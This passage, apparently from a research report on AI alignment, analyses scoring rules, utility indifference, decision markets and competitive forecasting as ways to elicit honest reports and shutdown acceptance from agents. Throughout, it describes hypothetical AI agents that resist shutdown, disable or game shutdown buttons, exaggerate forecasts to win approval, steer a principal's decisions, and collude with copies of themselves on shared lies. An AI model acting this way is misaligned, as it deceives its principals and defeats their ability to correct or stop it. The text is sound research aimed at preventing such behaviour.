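Finally, the principal must be able to collect what the agent owes. An approved plan might give the agent enough power to avoid any later charge. If the agent's benefit doesn't depend on the outcome, the principal can take the deduction as a fee before carrying out the decision, but it can apply the score only after the outcome is known. If the agent can escape the score after paying the fee, it no longer gains by lying, but it has no reason to be honest either.

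### Changing the agent's goals instead of paying it

Proposals for AI systems that accept being shut down apply the same cancellation to the system's goals. In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. Guarding the detonator more closely only gives the system another obstacle to overcome. If the system instead valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, because doing so would only complicate its plan.

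Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, give a version for a shutdown button. The agent pursues its normal goal, U_N, if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it pursues a shutdown goal, U_S, and receives a correction equal to

(expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses).

Suppose the agent expects 100 units from carrying on and 10 from shutting down. The correction adds 90 if it shuts down, so it expects 100 either way and would not give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. Boutilier's rule subtracts the agent's gain when the decision it wants is made, while this one makes up the agent's loss when the decision it doesn't want is made.

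The important difference is that nobody has to supply the 90. The correction is part of the agent's goals, so cancelling a stake of a million is no harder than cancelling a stake of 9. The developer also doesn't have to understand what the agent wants. According to Armstrong, the developer only needs to be able to inspect and change the agent's utility function. But a trained language model has no separate utility function to inspect and change.

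The idea also applies to reports. *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes a suggestion for an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone saw them. With a suitable correction, the system would value each answer as if the process had erased it, so it would gain nothing from people's reactions. If the system still received its score for erased answers, only the score would affect what it reported.

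*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a concert robot whose judgements affect its later rewards. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. If it gives out a wristband wrongly, it has a 1 percent chance of being caught and losing 1. It therefore gives everyone a wristband. The remedy is to reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification. The robot can't change that fact by handing out wristbands, so it gives them only to people it believes are old enough to drink.

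### What indifference fails to prevent

A correction fixed in advance soon becomes wrong. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 1,000 from carrying on, a correction of 90 leaves it with a strong reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues use a formula that recalculates the correction after each of the agent's actions, but they found that two problems remain.

First, the agent will not go to any trouble to ensure that machines it builds also obey the button. If they would ignore it, shutdown becomes less valuable under U_S, but the correction rises by the same amount. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which indifference keeps an agent under control, but also finds that the agent may build helpers that resist correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that, under a naive version of the correction, an agent may take the button apart if it has a use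 for the pieces.

The second problem is that the agent may arrange to be shut down whenever things go badly. Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The coin would then always be heads when the button isn't pressed, so the expected value without a press would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

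Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, instead lets the agent refuse any update or shutdown without penalty, but removes its reason to refuse. At each step, the agent's reward is the total it would be expected to achieve if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose that going straight to its target and refusing shutdown is worth 10, while a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. The best option is then to go straight there and accept shutdown, which earns 10 plus the bonus. The agent cares only about the reward for its current step, so it has no reason to protect later rewards.

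In Hudson's experiments, this produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds. Describing the goal in a prompt also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a shutdown. But the method needs an accurate prediction of what the agent would achieve by refusing, and a principal trying to elicit honest probabilities cannot assume it has one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids exact cancellation by ranking the agent's goals. The agent considers its task only when choosing among options that meet its safety goals equally well, so no stake in the task can outweigh those goals. Such an agent needs no compensation, like one that puts honesty above everything else, but developers must find a way to train it.

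### A share in the principal's success

The principal could give the agent an interest in making the right decision, instead of cancelling its interest in the decision. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation and sees only that plan's outcome.

An ordinary score can reward an expert more for recommending a bad plan than a good one. Under the Brier score, an expert who recommends a plan with a 0.8 chance of success and says so scores 0.84 on average, while an expert who recommends a plan that is certain to fail and says so scores 1. The principal can avoid this by giving the expert a fixed share of whatever the project earns or loses, so that the expert does best by recommending the best plan.

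Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment rule that rewards both good recommendations and honest predictions amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Selling the shares at rising prices also reveals what the expert thinks the project is worth. If the first share costs 1, the second 2 and so on, an expert who expects each share to pay 3.5 will buy three. Such a rule can give the expert a strict reason to reveal only the project's expected value. But if there are only two possible outcomes and the principal knows what each is worth, the principal can calculate the probability from the expected value. The principal must not let experts bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad plan.

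The proof assumes that the expert cares only about the payment. If the expert also has a stake in the decision, giving it a share of the project reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In the software example, where the principal gains 6 from a working update and loses 4 from a faulty one, an agent with a tenth of the project and no other stake recommends updates with at least a 0.4 chance of working. If approval itself is worth 0.09 to the agent, that threshold falls to 0.31. Doubling the agent's share raises it to 0.355, and the principal doesn't need to know the size of the stake to know that a larger share will help. But an agent that values approval at more than 4 will recommend every update, even if it owns the whole project.

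## Weakening the link between the report and the decision

An agent that values approval highly enough will lie even if it owns the whole project, because its report still determines whether it gets approval. The principal could remove that motive by deciding without the report. If the report changes nothing the agent cares about, the agent's total is its score plus an amount it cannot affect. A strictly proper score then makes honesty its best choice, even if the stake is a million. (This still assumes that the agent values every unit of score equally, so that it has no reason to hedge.)

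The principal can use such a report for other purposes, such as pricing insurance, provided the agent is indifferent to those too. But the report is useless for the approval decision. Lovén and Tarkoma describe this conflict between sorting and honesty. The principal can try to compromise by giving the report a little influence on the decision.

### Acting on a random share of reports

Suppose that after each report, the principal randomly decides whether to use it. With probability ρ it applies its approval threshold, and otherwise it does what it would have done without a report. This reduces the agent's effective stake from γ to ργ, so under the Brier score the band of misreported beliefs narrows from √(γ/β) to √(ργ/β). Acting on only 1 percent of reports narrows the band tenfold, but the principal then ignores the other 99 percent.

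To see whether this is a good exchange, consider the principal that gains 6 units from a working update and loses 4 from a faulty one, so its break-even probability is 0.4. If all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common, it earns an average of 1 unit per update by approving everything and 1.8 by approving only updates with beliefs above 0.4. Honest reports are therefore worth 0.8 units per update. The table shows how much of that value the principal keeps if it ignores a random share of the reports and approves the others when they are at least 0.4.

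| Share of reports acted on | Band when γ/β = 0.09 | Value of the reports | Band when γ/β = 1 | Value of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.35 | Everything below 0.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.29 | Everything below 0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.076 | 0.32 | 0.030 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |

With the smaller stake, the principal does best by acting on a random 89 percent or so of the reports, but this improves on acting on all of them by less than 0.01 units. With the larger stake, every agent passes if the principal always acts on the reports, so the reports are worthless. Acting on only 8 percent of them recovers 0.032 units, or 4 percent of what honest reports would be worth.

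Random use works better when combined with a higher approval threshold. When γ/β is 1, no threshold is high enough to correct for the exaggeration. If the principal acts on only a random 36 percent of reports, the effective ratio falls to 0.36, and a threshold of 1 correctly sorts the updates those reports cover. The reports are then worth 0.29 units per update.

The principal must also keep to the lottery. If its default is to approve, it will sometimes have to approve an update even after the agent has honestly reported that the update will almost certainly fail. An agent that expects the principal to ignore the lottery in such cases will treat its report as more influential than the announced share implies. An agent that can tell which reports count will do the same, and models can sometimes make a similar distinction between tests and real use.

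### Keeping the approval rule secret

The principal could instead use every report but hide the threshold, which weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it, as Boutilier observed.

An agent with γ/β = 0.09 might know only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. Within that range, each 0.01 it adds to its report raises its chance of approval by 5 percentage points. Under the Brier score, it does best to exaggerate beliefs between about 0.49 and 0.8, reporting 0.225 above its belief up to a maximum of 0.8. At lower beliefs, exaggerating isn't worthwhile. If it knew that the threshold was 0.7, it would exaggerate beliefs from 0.4 to 0.7, by up to 0.3. Hiding the threshold therefore makes the largest exaggeration smaller but slightly widens the range of beliefs that the agent exaggerates.

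The agent also learns a secret threshold over time from the principal's decisions. If the principal approves a report of 0.70 and refuses one of 0.68, the agent knows the threshold to within 0.02.

A random rule can blur the threshold permanently. Boutilier mentions a "soft max" policy, under which the probability of a decision rises smoothly with its expected value to the principal. In the software example, the principal might approve a report r with probability

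1/(1 + e^(4 − 10r)).

The probability of approval is one half at the break-even probability of 0.4 and rises fastest there. With γ/β = 0.09, no agent exaggerates by more than about 0.11. But the principal now approves 12 percent of updates with a reported probability of 0.2, and refuses 12 percent of those with a reported probability of 0.6. Under the Brier score, this policy reduces exaggeration but does not eliminate it. Boutilier suggests that such a policy could make honesty optimal if the penalties near the threshold were steep enough, though the principal would still knowingly take the worse decision some of the time.

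### Forecasts for options nobody takes

So far the principal has been able to find out whether a refused update would have worked. Many decisions don't allow this. A company that invests in solar energy will never learn what the same money would have earned in wind.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for choices of this kind in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the principal takes the option with the best forecast, and the market cancels all trades on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit the cancellation. Suppose the market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, and currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes the chance for solar is 1/3. If the trader corrects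 only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, the market cancels the solar trade, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The trader then expects to gain 1/9 of a unit of Brier score for the solar correction, and nobody tests the false claim about wind.

The trader doesn't otherwise care which kind of energy the company uses, but the method of payment gives them a stake in the decision.

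Othman and Sandholm had shown in 2010 that the same problem arises with a single expert. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) recounts their example of an expert who believes that one option has a 0.5 chance of a good result and another a 0.25 chance. The principal takes whichever looks better. If the expert reports honestly, the principal takes the first option, and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the expert says that the first option has only a 0.2 chance, the principal takes the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such manipulation if the principal always takes the option that looks best.

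A principal willing to take a random option can prevent it. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market is strictly proper only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. If the principal would never take some option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from every report, so the score cannot give each of them a strict reason to report their own belief.

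Besides giving every option a positive probability, the principal must divide each score by the probability of the option it took. Otherwise, the expert would care more about the forecasts that are likely to count. If the principal takes solar, which had a 1 percent chance, it multiplies the score for the solar forecast by 100. The expert then expects the same reward as if the principal had scored every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

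The principal can make the probability of choosing a bad option as small as it likes, but not zero. If the bad option would destroy a company's backups, the company would occasionally have to destroy them to keep its forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues note that perhaps nobody would believe a promise to do this. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that training an AI model on very rare choices takes a great deal of data.

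### When payments have a ceiling

Dividing by small probabilities also requires large payments. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the market creator's risk to a third party, but the third party must still be able to pay.

Suppose the principal in the software example stops testing refused updates. It approves every update with a report of at least 0.7, and a random 1 percent of the rest so that it can score low reports. It multiplies the scores of these randomly approved updates by 100. If it can pay at most 100 units, the score before multiplication can range only from 0 to 1, so the accuracy weight can be at most 1. If it tested every refused update, the same limit would allow a weight of 100.

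Suppose approval is worth 9 to the agent. With a weight of 100, the agent misreports beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7. With a weight of 1, reporting 0.7 gains it 8.91 rather than 9, because it would have had a 1 percent chance of approval anyway, and costs it at most 0.49 in expected score. It will therefore report at least 0.7 whatever it believes. The lottery has reduced the agent's influence by only 1 percent, but the penalty for lying by 99 percent.

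With a fixed ceiling on payments, this kind of lottery makes lying less attractive overall only if the principal approves more than half of the updates with low reports. Testing a random 1 percent of refused updates on an isolated machine would avoid the damage from faulty updates, but the principal would still have to multiply the scores from those tests by 100, so the accuracy weight would again be 1.

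The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not contradict this, because their experts have no preferences among the options. Boutilier's expert may want a particular decision, but the decision doesn't affect the event, just as the mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect the rain. An AI agent proposing its own plans could want a particular decision and also be predicting an event which that decision affects.

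### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also affect the event directly. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a published forecast of r, the chance of a run is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

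Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are each accurate once readers have reacted to them, but none has the highest expected Brier score. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.91 on average. A forecast of 1 raises the chance of a run to 0.946 and scores 0.946 on average, more than any other forecast. A system that maximized only its expected score would therefore announce that a run was certain, which would be slightly inaccurate and very harmful to the bank.

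The system has no interest in the bank, but proper scoring rules give better scores, on average, for events that are easier to predict. A forecaster who can make an event more predictable therefore has a reason to do so. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the report with the best expected score can differ from the event's true probability. Unless that report is 0 or 1, the gap equals the rate at which the probability rises with the forecast, multiplied by the report's distance from 0.5. If raising the forecast by 0.1 makes the event 0.02 more likely, that rate is 0.2 and the report can be wrong by up to 0.1.

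If there are only two outcomes and the principal knows a limit on the forecast's influence, a different score can make this error as small as the principal likes. But such a score must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical for paying people and may leave an AI model poorly trained over part of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

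Developers can avoid rewarding this kind of steering by training the system to match the outcomes of its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as given. Each new forecast then equals the probability that resulted from the previous one. In the bank example, a system that starts below 0.6 settles at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 settles at 0.9. Either final forecast is accurate, and the system did not choose it to improve its score. But if the system started above 0.6, the bank will probably still suffer a run.

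All these results concern a forecaster whose only goal is a good score. If the newspaper's system also stood to gain from a run, it would have another reason to predict one, and accurate training data would not remove that reason.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast can be accurate, because a forecast above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, and a forecast of 70 percent or less leaves it at 90. The best forecast under the Brier score is 70 percent, which denies the patient extra care.

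The hospital could ask for two forecasts of the patient's risk, one with extra care and one without. The forecaster then has the same opportunity as the trader in the decision market. If it answers honestly, the patient gets extra care and the forecaster expects a score of 0.84. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95 percent, the patient doesn't get extra care, and the forecaster expects a score of 0.91 for correctly predicting a 90 percent risk.

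Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own proper score minus the average score of the others. If the hospital's choice makes the result easier to predict, everyone's proper score rises equally, so nobody gains. When the forecasters disagree, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option.

Suppose both forecasters claim a 95 percent risk with extra care. The patient doesn't get the care, and both forecasters predict the result equally well, so each receives zero. But either one could do better by reporting the true 20 percent. The hospital would believe the more favourable forecast and provide the care, and the honest forecaster would beat its rival by 0.56 units. Exaggerating an option's benefits also fails, because the hospital would take that option and a rival could profit by predicting its result correctly.

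Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the principal takes the option it would have chosen with full information, and all forecasters are honest about that option. They have no reason to lie about the other options, but no strict reason to be honest about them either. If the principal wants honest forecasts for more options, it can randomize among only the ones it would be willing to take, so it never has to risk a disastrous option, as it does in Chen and colleagues' result. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this competitive form can achieve the result.

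In a small simulation with eight possible actions, Hudson trained models whose forecasts affected a simulated principal's choice. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer the principal towards predictable actions, and their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate. Models trained to compete remained accurate, and the principal made better choices. Competition also removed most of the steering from models that had already learned it. The simulation tested the incentive directly, because training deliberately exposed the models to the effect of their forecasts on the choice, but the models had no goal apart from the score.

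### Competitors with the same stake

Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters know the same things and care only about their scores. If one of them also wants approval for a software update, competition may add nothing to the penalty for lying.

Suppose two agents both believe that an update has a 0.4 chance of working, and the principal approves it if the more favourable report is at least 0.7. The principal also tests the updates it refuses, so it can score every report. An agent that reports 0.7 while its rival reports 0.4 expects to score 0.09β less than its rival, which is the same amount it would lose by lying if it had no rival. If approval is worth more than 0.09β to either agent, the principal will approve a bad update. Adding more agents increases this risk, because a single agent with a large enough stake can win approval.

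The principal could average the two reports instead. Hudson shows that with two forecasters who care only about their scores, averaging also leads to the right choice, provided the principal ranks options by expected value. Averaging also makes it harder for one agent to win approval alone. If the other agent reports 0.4, the first has to report 1 to bring the average to 0.7, which lowers its expected score by 0.36β.

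This protection weakens if both agents want approval. When one reports 0.7, the other also needs to report only 0.7. An agent that switched to reporting honestly would gain 0.09β in score but lose the approval, so both keep lying if approval is worth more than 0.09β to each. For stakes between 0.09β and 0.36β, joint honesty and joint lying are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each agent expects the other to do.

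Agents with a stake in the decision are more dangerous still if they can choose their reports together. In the 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson finds that cooperation can help the principal if the agents care only about their scores. When the reports of three or more agents are averaged, one agent may be unable to correct the others' lies, but all the agents except one can together expose the remaining one if it lies and take its score. If the agents also share a stake in approval, cooperation hurts the principal instead. The competitive scores always add up to zero, so the group loses nothing when all its members report 0.7, and any shared benefit from approval, however small, makes lying worthwhile for the group. With separate Brier scores, each member would lose 0.09β by telling the same lie.

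Copies of one AI model are convenient competitors because they have the same information, as Hudson's proof requires, and Hudson's experiments set a model against itself. But copies would probably also share any outside goal, and they might tell the same lie without communicating, because they would reason the same way. Models from different developers are less likely to share a goal, but they are also less likely to have the same information. Competition still worked in the simulation, however, when random changes to the model made the two forecasts differ.
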